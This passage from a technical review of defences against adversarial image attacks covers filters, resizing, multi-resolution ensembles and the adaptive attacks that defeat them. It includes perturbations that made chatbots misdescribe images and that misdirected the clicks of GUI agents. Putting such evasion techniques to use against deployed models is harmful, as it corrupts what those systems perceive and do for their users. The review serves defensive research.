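| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 53.00% | 91.18% |
| ImageNet, no filter | 2.78% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 68.11% | 65.40% |
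| ImageNet, 3×3 median | 67.22% | 62.10% |

The gains are large, but on CIFAR-10 the smallest square median filter also raises the error rate on clean images from about 5% to about 11%. On ImageNet, going from a 2×2 to a 3×3 window lowers clean accuracy by another 3.3 points and brings no average gain against the attacks. The larger window does better against FGSM (33% accuracy, up from 22%) but worse against several attacks that make smaller changes. Against a small perturbation, the 2×2 window already gives most of the protection a filter can provide, and a wider one mainly removes more image detail.

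The median filter was strongest against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. These changes resemble the isolated black and white specks that median filters were designed to remove. Against one such attack on CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter raised accuracy from 0% to between 85% and 88%, depending on the target label. Rounding the colours to four bits gave at most 10%, because rounding cannot undo a large change.

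### Adjusting the filter to the image

A filter of fixed strength can be too strong for one image and too weak for another, so Liang and colleagues set the strength by each image's entropy, a measure of how much information the pixel values carry. A uniform grey square has zero entropy, while a busy photograph has high entropy.

Liang and colleagues' detector rounds the pixel values of every image, using wide intervals when the image's entropy is low and narrow ones when it is high. It then smooths the image only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. A handwritten digit therefore gets heavy rounding and no smoothing, while a photograph gets light rounding followed by smoothing. Liang and colleagues reason that an attacker has to perturb a simple image strongly (in their example, at least 50 times as strongly as a colour photograph), so light rounding would not remove the perturbation. They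 also reason that smoothing would damage the thin strokes that identify a digit. If filtering changes the label, the detector rejects the image.

Liang and colleagues tested this detector on 21,673 adversarial examples from attackers who did not know about it. It caught 95.00% of them, and 97.81% of the images it rejected were adversarial. The second figure depends on the share of adversarial images in the test, and would be much lower if almost none of the images were adversarial.

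An entry in the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences also relied on a median filter. Attackers did not have the defences' code, so this was another test of filters against attackers who could not adapt to them.

### Attacking through the median filter

Attackers who knew about the filter succeeded much more often. Liang and colleagues reasonably claim that their detector makes attacks harder, but they report that attacks designed around it still succeeded 67.37% of the time.

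He and colleagues tested the median filter of feature squeezing more directly, by making it part of the network under attack. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\| x' - x \|_2^2 \; + \; c \cdot P(F(x'))$$

Here x′ is the altered image, and F is the classifier with the median filter in front. The penalty P is high while F still gives the right label and falls as F gets closer to giving a wrong one. The constant c sets how much weight the attack puts on getting a wrong label relative to keeping the change small. If the filter protected the classifier, the attack would need a larger change to succeed.

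The attack succeeded on every image, for every window size. The table gives the average L2 norm of the changes on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Median window | Average distortion needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.38 |
| 2×2 | 1.57 |
| 3×3 | 1.29 |
| 1×5 | 0.931 |
| 5×1 | 0.943 |
| 5×5 | 0.612 |

A distortion of 1.38 is roughly equivalent to turning two black pixels white, or changing all 784 pixels by 5% of the full range. The 2×2 window raised the distortion the attack needed by 14%. The 3×3 window, which had given the best accuracy against unaware attackers, lowered it slightly, and the 5×5 window cut it by more than half. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed a distortion of 0.214 without a filter and 0.205 with a 2×2 median. He and colleagues used at most 100 images per dataset, so the small differences may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large drop at 5×5,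 especially as the 1×5 and 5×1 windows also lowered the distortion needed.

TensorFlow, the software that He and colleagues used, had no median filter, so they wrote one that let the attack send each output pixel's gradient entry back to the input pixel whose value it had copied. Until then, the missing filter had given feature squeezing some protection.

### Why a larger window can make the attack easier

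He and colleagues do not explain why the 5×5 window helped the attacker. One likely reason is that a median filter, unlike a blur, can make a perturbation larger.

Take a row of pixels that crosses a white stroke three pixels wide:

$$0,\; 0,\; 1,\; 1,\; 1,\; 0,\; 0$$

A five-pixel median does not change this row, because each window centred on a stroke pixel holds three white pixels and two black ones. If an attacker darkens the middle pixel of the stroke from 1 to 1 − a, each of those three windows holds the values 0, 0, 1 − a, 1 and 1, whose median is 1 − a. The filter therefore darkens all three stroke pixels by a, and the stroke disappears when a reaches 1. The L2 norm of the perturbation grows from a before filtering to √3·a, or about 1.73a, afterwards.

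A three-pixel median turns the same change into a change at the two edges of the stroke, so the norm of the perturbation grows only to 1.41a. A five-pixel mean instead spreads the change over five pixels at a fifth of its height, which shrinks the norm to 0.45a.

The attack can find this weak point by following the gradient. Once the middle pixel is slightly darker than its neighbours, all three outputs take its value, and the backward pass adds their gradient entries at that pixel.

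The effect is stronger in two dimensions. Under a 5×5 median, a long vertical stroke three pixels wide fills 15 of the 25 pixels in each window centred on it. If the attacker darkens three of every five pixels in the stroke's middle column, the median darkens the whole stroke. Every three changed pixels in the input become fifteen in the output, so the norm of the change grows by a factor of √5, about 2.2. Under a 3×3 median, darkening two of every three pixels in the middle column darkens both edges of the stroke, and the norm grows by a factor of √3.

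The wide window also damages images even without an attack. A 5×5 median deletes a stroke two pixels wide, because the stroke fills only 10 of the 25 pixels in the window. When parts of the digit are missing, the classifier starts with a smaller margin, as the linear account of blurring would predict. The MNIST figures do not separate the effect of this loss from that of the growth of the perturbation.

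The 2×2 window may have helped the defender slightly because of how the code picks the median. The window's four pixels have two middle values, and Xu and colleagues' code uses the larger one, which thickens white strokes. If He and colleagues followed the same rule, the filter would have made the digits bolder and a little harder to alter.

### Getting past the detector

To defeat feature squeezing, an attacker needs an image that gets the same wrong label with and without the filters, because the detector compares these predictions. To find such images, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the plain image and one on the median-filtered image, and gave their gradients equal weight. Rounding to fewer colours has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation. They still checked its effect at each step, keeping an image only if its total score stayed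 under the detector's threshold. They restarted the search from several random points.

This worked on every image too. On MNIST, with 1-bit colour and a 2×2 median, the average distortion was 4.76, well above the 1.38 needed to fool an undefended classifier. Most of the increase came from the rounding, which alone had required 3.86. On CIFAR-10, with 3-bit colour and a 2×2 median, the average was 0.601. The detector's average score, which is higher for more suspicious images, was 0.168 for the adversarial CIFAR-10 images and 0.225 for the clean ones.

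On CIFAR-10, the attack on 3-bit rounding alone used a distortion of 0.945, more than the attack on both squeezers together. An image that gets the same wrong label from all three branches also defeats the rounding, so adding the median filter cannot have made the rounding easier to beat. The attack on rounding alone must have used a distortion much larger than the smallest one that would work. Even an adaptive attack shows only that a given distortion is enough, and a better search may find a smaller one.

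Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They ran the same attack on their own MNIST classifier, but with a detection threshold of 0.0029 instead of He and colleagues' 0.3076, so the predictions had to agree almost perfectly to avoid detection. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the two targeted versions on 44% and 24%. Many of the altered digits were hard to recognise. Choosing the cutoff between black and white at random lowered the untargeted rate to 17.0%, but an attack on three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5% and distorted the images even more.

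Their strongest figure, a drop in the untargeted attack's success to 1%, is less convincing because they got it by clipping finished perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. An attacker who had to stay within 0.3 would search from the start for a perturbation that works within that limit.

1-bit rounding does help the defender on MNIST, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and a change of 0.3 cannot push such a pixel across a cutoff at 0.5. The median filter does not provide this protection. The benefit of rounding also depends on images that are black and white to begin with, and Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on colour images.

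### The same test in 2026

A recent comparison in *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives no sign that a defence that failed on small networks does better on the classifiers developed since 2017. The attack targets a system that splits its work between a device and a remote server. A small network on the device labels each image. If its two most likely labels are too close in probability, the device sends the image to a larger network on the server. The attacker perturbs images to make the small network unsure and flood the server with work, which raises the share of images forwarded from 46.3% to 99.9%.

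Gu and colleagues applied twelve preprocessing settings to the small network's input, including a 3×3 median filter, a median filter combined with colour rounding (modelled on feature squeezing), JPEG compression, and random resizing with padding. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 40 steps.

| Attacker | Share of attacked images sent to the server |
|---|---|
| Unaware, against JPEG at quality 50 (the best defence) | 85.6% |
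| Unaware, against feature squeezing or random resizing | 91–93% |
| Aware, against any of the twelve settings | at least 99.8% |

The filters helped little even against the unaware attacker, and the aware attacker eliminated that small benefit. For the median filter and the other deterministic steps, the aware attacker used BPDA, the shortcut that leaves the filter out of the backward pass. BPDA fails completely in the four-pixel example but worked well enough here, perhaps because a small median filter often returns values close to the original pixels and because the attack had 40 steps to correct its errors.

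At its strongest settings, the preprocessing also lowered the small network's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points, from 73.1%, and raised the share of those images sent to the server by up to 7.5 points. A filter that degrades the image lowers the network's confidence in its answer, which is part of what an attacker tries to do in this system.

The result is limited evidence about blurring. The attack only needs to make the network uncertain, which is easier than making it give a wrong label, and Gu and colleagues do not report how often the aware attacks changed the label. Their "Gaussian" setting adds random noise to the image rather than blurring it. The filters were also tested at a perturbation budget of 8/255, sixteen times the 0.5/255 at which the attack already sends nearly every image to the server without preprocessing. A filter could have forced the attack to use a perturbation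 several times larger without this test showing it.

### What a test against an unaware attacker can show

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) did test a Gaussian blur, but only against attacks designed without taking it into account. The attacks target OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that operate computers by taking a screenshot and an instruction and returning the coordinates to click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the right button, and a targeted attack succeeds if the click lands on a button the attacker chose. This is not plain label prediction either, so neither 2026 paper repeats the 2017 experiments exactly.

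| | OS-Atlas, no blur | OS-Atlas, blur | UGround, no blur | UGround, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack success | 75.07% | 20.92% | 72.93% | 13.09% |
| Targeted attack success | 44.86% | 3.12% | 62.67% | 2.25% |
| Clean accuracy | 84.20% | 80.82% | 88.29% | 87.66% |

These figures look very good for the defender, and clean accuracy falls only slightly. The remaining untargeted successes slightly overstate the attack's effect, because the blur itself causes some of the errors. On OS-Atlas, the blur alone makes the model fail at least 4% of the tasks it would otherwise get right.

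Ran and Zhao's blur is very light, with σ = 1 and a three-pixel window, which gives weights of about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. Along one axis, it reduces a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel to 10% of its height and reverses its signs, but it leaves a wave eight pixels long at 84% of its height. An attacker who knew about the blur could still perturb the image effectively at slightly lower frequencies, and could compute the exact gradient with one extra convolution. Ran and Zhao say that their result does not establish robustness against such an attacker. Experience with median filters suggests that the attacker would remove most of the protection, but nobody has measured this on these two models.

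Testing a filter against attacks made without knowledge of it still answers some practical questions. It shows how the filter affects adversarial images that already exist, or those from an attacker who has no way to learn about the filter. It also measures the loss of accuracy on clean images, which doesn't depend on the attacker. If an attack gets past the filter in this test, a better-informed attacker can use the same attack, which is enough to reject the filter without an adaptive test. An adaptive test is needed only if the filter stops the attacks.

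How well a filter does also depends heavily on which unaware attack the tester picks. *DP-TRAE* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks against the same preprocessing defences. The paper's own attack is meant to protect private photographs from automatic analysis, with a perturbation that the owner can later remove. It computes a perturbation on known networks, then refines it by querying the target. DP-RAE is an earlier version of this attack. SimBA, SimBA-DCT and SurFree rely on queries alone. None of the five adapts to the defences. The figures are attack success rates.

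| Attack | Spatial squeezing | Gaussian blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 4.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| SimBA-DCT | 7.8% | 32.4% | 23.5% |
| SurFree | 20.0% | 23.7% | 54.0% |
| DP-RAE | 63.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| DP-TRAE | 89.9% | 50.7% | 82.3% |

A defender who tested spatial squeezing only against SimBA would think that it stopped more than 95% of attacks. Against DP-TRAE it stops about 10%. Gaussian blur was the best of the three against the strongest attack, but half of the adversarial images still got through, and Du and colleagues do not report what the blur cost in clean accuracy. (Random resizing let 54.5% of DP-TRAE's images through, and super-resolution, which enlarges the image and fills in new detail, 88.3%.)

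SimBA's weak results make sense because it changes one pixel value at a time, and small filters are good at removing isolated changes. DP-TRAE's starting perturbation comes from an attack that blurs the gradient at every step. This blurring may help the perturbation remain effective against a filter it wasn't designed for, but the five attacks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether it does.

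## Does changing the resolution of the input protect a classifier?

Resizing an image can defeat an adversarial perturbation without removing any of it. A perturbation works because its values line up with the patterns that a network responds to, and a slight change of size or position misaligns them. This stops many attackers who don't know about the resizing, but those who do can get past most of the protection, usually by computing a perturbation that works across many possible sizes and positions.

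### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts two random steps in front of an ordinary classifier. The first resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places the result at a random position in a square 331 pixels wide and fills the border with zeros. An image of width s has (332 − s)² possible positions, so there are 12,528 combinations of width and position in total. The defence draws a new combination for every image.

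The classifier needs no retraining and loses little accuracy. Inception v3 still got 97.3% right on a set of images it had classified perfectly without the random steps, and three other networks got between 98.3% and 99.3%.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence against three attackers who knew different amounts about it. The first didn't know about it. The second computed the perturbation through a single fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre. The third, who knew the most, used 21 fixed patterns at once, covering five sizes and up to five positions for each. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy under attack.

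| Attack | No defence | Unaware attacker | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

FGSM is the weakest of these attacks on the undefended network but the strongest on the defended one. Xie and colleagues explain this by saying that attacks with many steps overfit to the exact network they were run on. The size of the change could matter too, because DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for the smallest change that gives a wrong label, and a slight disturbance may be enough to undo it.

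Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) tested the same defence against I-FGSM with a budget of 16/255, and Inception v3 still classified 90.6% of the images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 7.0% against a variant of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the gradients. Cihang Xie and colleagues had devised this variant themselves to make perturbations transfer between networks.

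### Why a few pixels make a difference

Enlarging an image from 299 to 330 pixels stretches every wave in it by about 10%. A wave that repeats every four pixels then repeats every 4.4, and after about 21 pixels it is half a cycle out of step with the original, so the network receives −ε where the attacker wanted +ε. A 64-pixel wave would need about 340 pixels to shift that far, which is more than the width of the image. Random resizing therefore disrupts mainly fine-grained perturbations, as a blur does, but unlike a blur it leaves them in the image.

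This calculation treats the network as a linear classifier with each weight tied to one pixel. Real networks tolerate some stretching and shifting, but they behave similarly here. When Xie and colleagues enlarged images from 330 to 331 pixels, Inception v3 correctly classified 97.8% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples. This resize leaves one edge of the image in place and moves the other by one pixel, which is just enough to reverse a perturbation there that changes sign from one pixel to the next.

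The defence also did well in the NIPS 2017 competition, where attackers did not have its code. It scored 0.924 and came second out of 107 entries, while the same network without it scored 0.773 and came 56th. That network had undergone adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to resist adversarial examples by training on them. The entry also flipped images at random and averaged its predictions over 30 patterns, so resizing and padding may not account for the whole improvement.

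### Averaging over the random choices

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once "computationally impossible". Anish Athalye and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), got past the defence without one. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), raises the average loss over the defender's random choices. If t is one random resize and pad, then

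$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x J(t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(t_i(x), y)$$

The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by averaging the gradients for k random patterns. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and drawing new patterns at every step lets the errors of different steps partly cancel. An attack with 100 steps and ten patterns per step would use 1,000 draws. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on 21 fixed patterns had overfitted to them. Overfitting is much harder when the patterns keep changing.

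Suppose the defender of the four-pixel classifier with weights w = (3, −1, 1, −3) leaves the ring of pixels in place half the time and otherwise shifts it one place left or right with equal probability. An attacker who subtracts ε · sign(w) from the input lowers the score by 8ε when the ring stays in place but raises it by 8ε when the ring moves, so the attack does not change the average score.

The average gradient over the three positions is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Subtracting ε times its signs lowers the score by 4ε when the ring stays in place and has no effect when it moves. The most damage this attack can do is less than before, but it never helps the defender. The blur [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] produced the same gradient from w, because averaging over small shifts is the same as blurring the gradient for a linear classifier.

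Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, measured the effect on the defence that had come second in 2017. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images with a budget of 32/255, twice the usual one, and their source models included the network that the defence uses. The first row of the table shows ordinary MI-FGSM. In the other rows, the attack applies the defence's random resizing and padding at every step, so the momentum term combines gradients from different resizing and padding patterns.

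| Attack | Steps | Success on the network alone | Success with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.84% |
| MI-FGSM through the defence | 10 | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| MI-FGSM through the defence | 100 | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| MI-FGSM through the defence | 500 | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| MI-FGSM through the defence | 1,000 | 91.7% | 90.5% |

With the same number of steps, optimising through the defence raised the targeted success rate against it from 0.84% to 90.5%. The perturbations also transferred better to NASNet, a network that was not among the source models and does no random resizing. The success rate there rose from 0.52% to 71.5%.

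The attack needs a lot of computation because its target keeps changing. The competition's time limit allowed only about ten steps, so Sharma and colleagues also blurred the gradient in their own entry. Untargeted attacks were easier. Ordinary MI-FGSM, computed on eight networks in seven steps, fooled the defence on 71.5% of images.

A defender could add more randomness. Sharma and colleagues tried dropping 10% of the pixels, filling the gaps by smoothing, and adding NASNet as a second classifier. The 1,000-step attack then succeeded on only 22.0% of images, but clean accuracy fell to 77.8%. That attack did not account for the dropped pixels. Sharma and colleagues also tried to optimise through the dropping but failed, so it remains unclear whether a better attack could do so.

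### Super-resolution

Mustafa and colleagues also resize the image, but always by the same factor. Their defence first converts the image into wavelet coefficients and moves each one towards zero by a threshold, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 2, a coefficient of 5 becomes 3 and one of 1.5 becomes 0. The defence then rebuilds the image and doubles its width and height with a super-resolution network. An unmodified classifier labels the enlarged image.

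The reasoning is that a super-resolution network has learned what natural photographs look like, so its output should be closer to a natural photograph than the adversarial example was. Mustafa and colleagues also tested plain resizing, which involves no training on photographs. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy when the attacker doesn't account for the preprocessing. The last column is for a version of MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack.

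| Preprocessing | Clean | I-FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | MI-FGSM with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Wavelets and super-resolution | 90.9% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 28.7% |
| Super-resolution only | 90.4% | 89.7% | 90.5% | 26.1% |
| Enlarge by two, copying pixels | 94.9% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 16.1% |
| Enlarge by two, bilinear | 94.3% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 10.2% |
| Shrink by two, then enlarge, bilinear | 86.2% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 3.5% |

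Copying each pixel into a block of four removes nothing from the image, since keeping one pixel per block recovers the original. Yet it gives most of the protection that super-resolution gives against the first two attacks, and it lowers clean accuracy less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the change of scale rather than from what the super-resolution network learned from photographs.

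Shrinking the image and enlarging it again discards fine detail, but it protects the classifier much less and lowers accuracy on clean images by nearly ten percentage points. Because the image returns to its original size, whatever remains of the perturbation lines up with the network's features again.

Mustafa and colleagues report 45.9% accuracy under I-FGSM when they enlarge adversarial examples by copying pixels and then shrink them by picking one pixel per block. These two steps should return each image unchanged, so accuracy should have stayed at the 10.1% measured without resizing. Some other part of their processing, perhaps rounding or the placement of the sampling points, must have altered the images, and it may have affected the other resizing results too.

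Enlarging images too much makes a classifier less accurate even without an attack. On unattacked images that Inception v3 originally classified correctly, its accuracy was 97.2% after doubling their size, 79.0% after tripling it and 59.2% after quadrupling it.

Attackers who knew the whole defence reduced accuracy much further than those who ignored the preprocessing. With I-FGSM and a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 30.7%, compared with 90.1% when the attacker ignored the preprocessing. With FGSM at 10/255, it was 36.0%, compared with 70.1%.

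Even 30.7% may overstate the defence's robustness. Under MI-FGSM, accuracy was 30.6% with the defence and 1.4% without it. Part of that difference could be due to gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients less useful to the attacker without eliminating adversarial examples. Mustafa and colleagues argue against this partly by noting that multi-step attacks beat FGSM, as they should when gradients are informative. But they cite results on undefended networks, which aren't evidence about gradients through the defence. They also report that EOT reduced accuracy by only 8.9 points at 8/255, but EOT helps against defences that use randomness, and this one doesn't.

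### Mismatched preprocessing in face recognition

Cropping and resizing can hinder an attacker even when they aren't meant as a defence, and many systems do both routinely. A face recognition system typically finds the face in a photograph, crops the image around it, resizes the crop and compares it with stored faces. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the exact recognition network but not the system's preprocessing. An attack succeeded if the system failed to match the altered photograph to the right person.

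All three attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images when the attacker and the system used the same face detector, but success fell to as low as 22% when they used different ones. A different detector crops the face differently, so the perturbation reaches the network at another size and position. In one test, though, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attacks weakened.

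Even with a matching detector, alignment could fail because the perturbation could change where the detector drew the box. Croft and colleagues measured the similarity between the original and altered faces on a scale from −1 to 1, where lower is better for the attacker. When the detector ran again on the altered photograph, similarity under the LowKey attack rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

The interpolation method used to shrink the crop made little difference in most cases. When LowKey was set up for area averaging, the similarity was −0.59 if the system used area averaging and −0.48 if it used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which picks pixels without averaging them. Changing the interpolation method alters the fine detail but not the face's size or position.

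The one clear exception was MI-FGSM when it assumed nearest-neighbour interpolation. The similarity was 0.99 when the system used any of the other three methods, so the attack had almost no effect. Croft and colleagues report that interpolation did not affect success rates, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. The attack probably failed because nearest-neighbour shrinking gives most pixels a gradient of zero. MI-FGSM leaves those pixels unchanged, and a system that averages over areas dilutes the changes to the few others. This does not explain why MI-FGSM also did badly, with a similarity of 0.87, when the system used nearest-neighbour interpolation too. LowKey avoids the problem of zero gradients by including a blurred copy of the image in its loss, which spreads the gradient to neighbouring pixels.

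Averaging over possible preprocessing helped the attacks here too. Croft and colleagues computed the loss over nine versions of each image, five cropped by randomly chosen detectors and four randomly resized. Against a system using the OpenCV detector, LowKey's success rose from 66% to 90% and MI-FGSM's from 69% to 89%. The random detectors came from the same software library as the system's detector and may have included it, so the gain against an unfamiliar detector could be smaller.

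### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, give the classifier several resolutions of the same image together. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories. From each 32-pixel-wide image, the defence makes copies at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels:

$$x_i = \mathrm{Up}\big(\mathrm{Down}(x, d_i) + z_1\big) + z_2$$

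Here dᵢ is the width of the copy, and z₁ and z₂ are random noise added before and after the copy is enlarged to full size. The defence also shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It stacks the four copies into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three, and the classifier trains on these stacks.

Adding noise at both stages makes sense because full-size noise hides only fine perturbations. This noise typically changes a pixel by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. But averaged over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, independent noise shrinks to about 0.0125, so a coarse perturbation would still stand out. Noise added to a pixel of the 4-pixel copy covers a whole block once the copy is enlarged, so it does not average out within the block.

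The defence also combines predictions from the network's layers, using a rule called CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the earlier layers often still indicate the right label after an attack on the final answer, so they trained a small classifier on each layer. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
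|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Several resolutions and voting layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best earlier adversarially trained network | 73.7% | 42.7% |

These were remarkable results for networks that had not been through adversarial training, but AutoAttack was not designed for this defence.

### How CrossMax hides the gradient

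CrossMax prevents one badly fooled layer from determining the answer. It also gives a gradient-based attack very little gradient information to use, as an invented example with four layers and two labels shows.

| Layer | Cat score | Dog score | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |

The attack has made layer 4 score "dog" much higher than "cat". Averaging the layers' scores gives 3 for "cat" and 3.75 for "dog", so the attack would succeed. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives the adjusted columns. It then subtracts the highest value in each adjusted column, which is zero here. Finally, it takes the third-highest value for each label, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the classifier outputs "cat".

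The "cat" result is a layer's highest score minus itself, so it looks constant to the attacker. The "dog" result depends only on layer 3, so the gradient does not reflect the other layers. Once layer 3's value rises above −1, the third-highest value comes from layer 2 instead, and the gradient abruptly changes direction.

### Attacking the ensemble

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original tests were strong enough. They plotted how the loss changes around an image and found sharp spikes, mostly due to the defence's randomness. They also altered the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget, but the original attack found one for only 60% of images.

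They then built a stronger attack in stages, starting from projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of iterated FGSM that brings the perturbation back within the budget after every step. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, for networks trained with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's public code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
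| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average improved the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. The attacker uses the average only to compute the perturbation, then tests it on the unmodified defence. The perturbation should have failed there if the robustness had come from CrossMax itself.

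The second attack adjusts its step size and starts with a budget of 3ε, then reduces it to 2ε and finally to ε. The larger initial budget makes it easier to find a promising direction, and the final perturbation is still within ε.

Zhang and colleagues' final figures are far below those of good adversarially trained networks. They are only upper limits on the robustness of the whole defence, so they don't measure how much robustness the multi-resolution input provides without the voting layers. They also don't cover the larger combination of three networks, which was not public, that gave Fort and Lakshminarayanan their best results.

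### The error in the first attack

Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy near zero in the first version of their report, in November 2024, but their attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran in several rounds, and each round applied that limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) reran the code for *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and measured perturbations of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 out of 255 after the first four rounds. At up to 8/255 per round, twenty rounds could have reached 160/255.

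Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the lower success rates in February 2025. Their corrected attack saves the finished images to disk, and a separate program then evaluates the attack on them.

Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers. The networks and attacks differed from those behind the corrected 13.6%, so the two results don't contradict each other. He argues that some successful attacks within the budget change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images and a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the attacker's label, "road" instead of "house" and "mountain" instead of "sea". Two tiny images are not enough to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations had a recognisable meaning.

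### Building a perturbation from several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used several resolutions to attack. They write the perturbation as a sum of layers, each stored at its own width r and enlarged to the full width:

$$P = \sum_{r} U_r P_r$$

Uᵣ is the matrix that enlarges a layer. The attack adjusts all the layers together to make the image match a chosen text according to CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and texts match. The fullest version uses layers of every width from 1 to 224 pixels.

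This allows exactly the same perturbations as an ordinary attack, because the 224-pixel layer could produce any of them alone. It even has about 75 times as many numbers to adjust. What changes is the direction of each step. If g is the gradient for the full-size image, the gradient for layer r is Uᵣᵀg, and the combined step moves the image along

$$\sum_{r} U_r U_r^{\top} g$$

Nearly every layer contributes to coarse patterns, but only the largest layers contribute to the finest ones. An example uses the weights (3, −1, 1, −3) of the four-pixel classifier as the gradient, with layers of four, two and one pixels that are enlarged by copying. The four-pixel layer contributes the gradient, the two-pixel layer contributes (2, 2, −2, −2), and the one-pixel layer contributes nothing because the gradient's entries add up to zero. The total is (5, 1, −1, −5), which has the same signs as the blurred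 weights.

On CLIP, an ordinary full-size perturbation aimed at a text about the University of Cambridge looked like noise. When random noise and small random shifts were added during the attack, the shapes of buildings appeared, and using all the resolutions produced a clear picture. So the random shifts, which average over positions as EOT does, account for part of the effect.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan then tested such perturbations on four chatbots available in 2024. They altered a photograph of a sea turtle to match the text "a cannon" and asked each chatbot what it showed. At a perturbation size of 20/255, all four described a turtle. At 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle at 40/255 and first mentioned a cannon at 70/255. The researchers also altered a photograph of Stephen Hawking towards a Rick Astley music video.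 Gemini declined to answer, even for the original photograph, but the other three began to describe a singer or the song at 30/255.

The budgets were large, starting at nearly twice the usual 16/255, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not measure the budget at which people would also start to see a cannon. They also did not test an ordinary full-size perturbation on the chatbots at the same budgets, so the test shows that the multi-resolution perturbations transfer, but not how much the extra resolutions help.

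## Does it help to train with the filter or build it into the network?

Putting a filter in front of a finished classifier lowers its accuracy partly because the network never learned from filtered images. Training with the filter in place can recover some of that accuracy, but it can also restore the network's sensitivity to perturbations that the filter weakens. For example, the blur [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] halves a wave four pixels long, and a linear classifier can compensate by doubling its weight on that wave. It then responds to four-pixel waves as strongly as it did without the filter, whether they come from the photograph or the perturbation. Only detail that the filter erases completely, such as the alternating wave, remains useless to the attacker.

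### Training on blurred images

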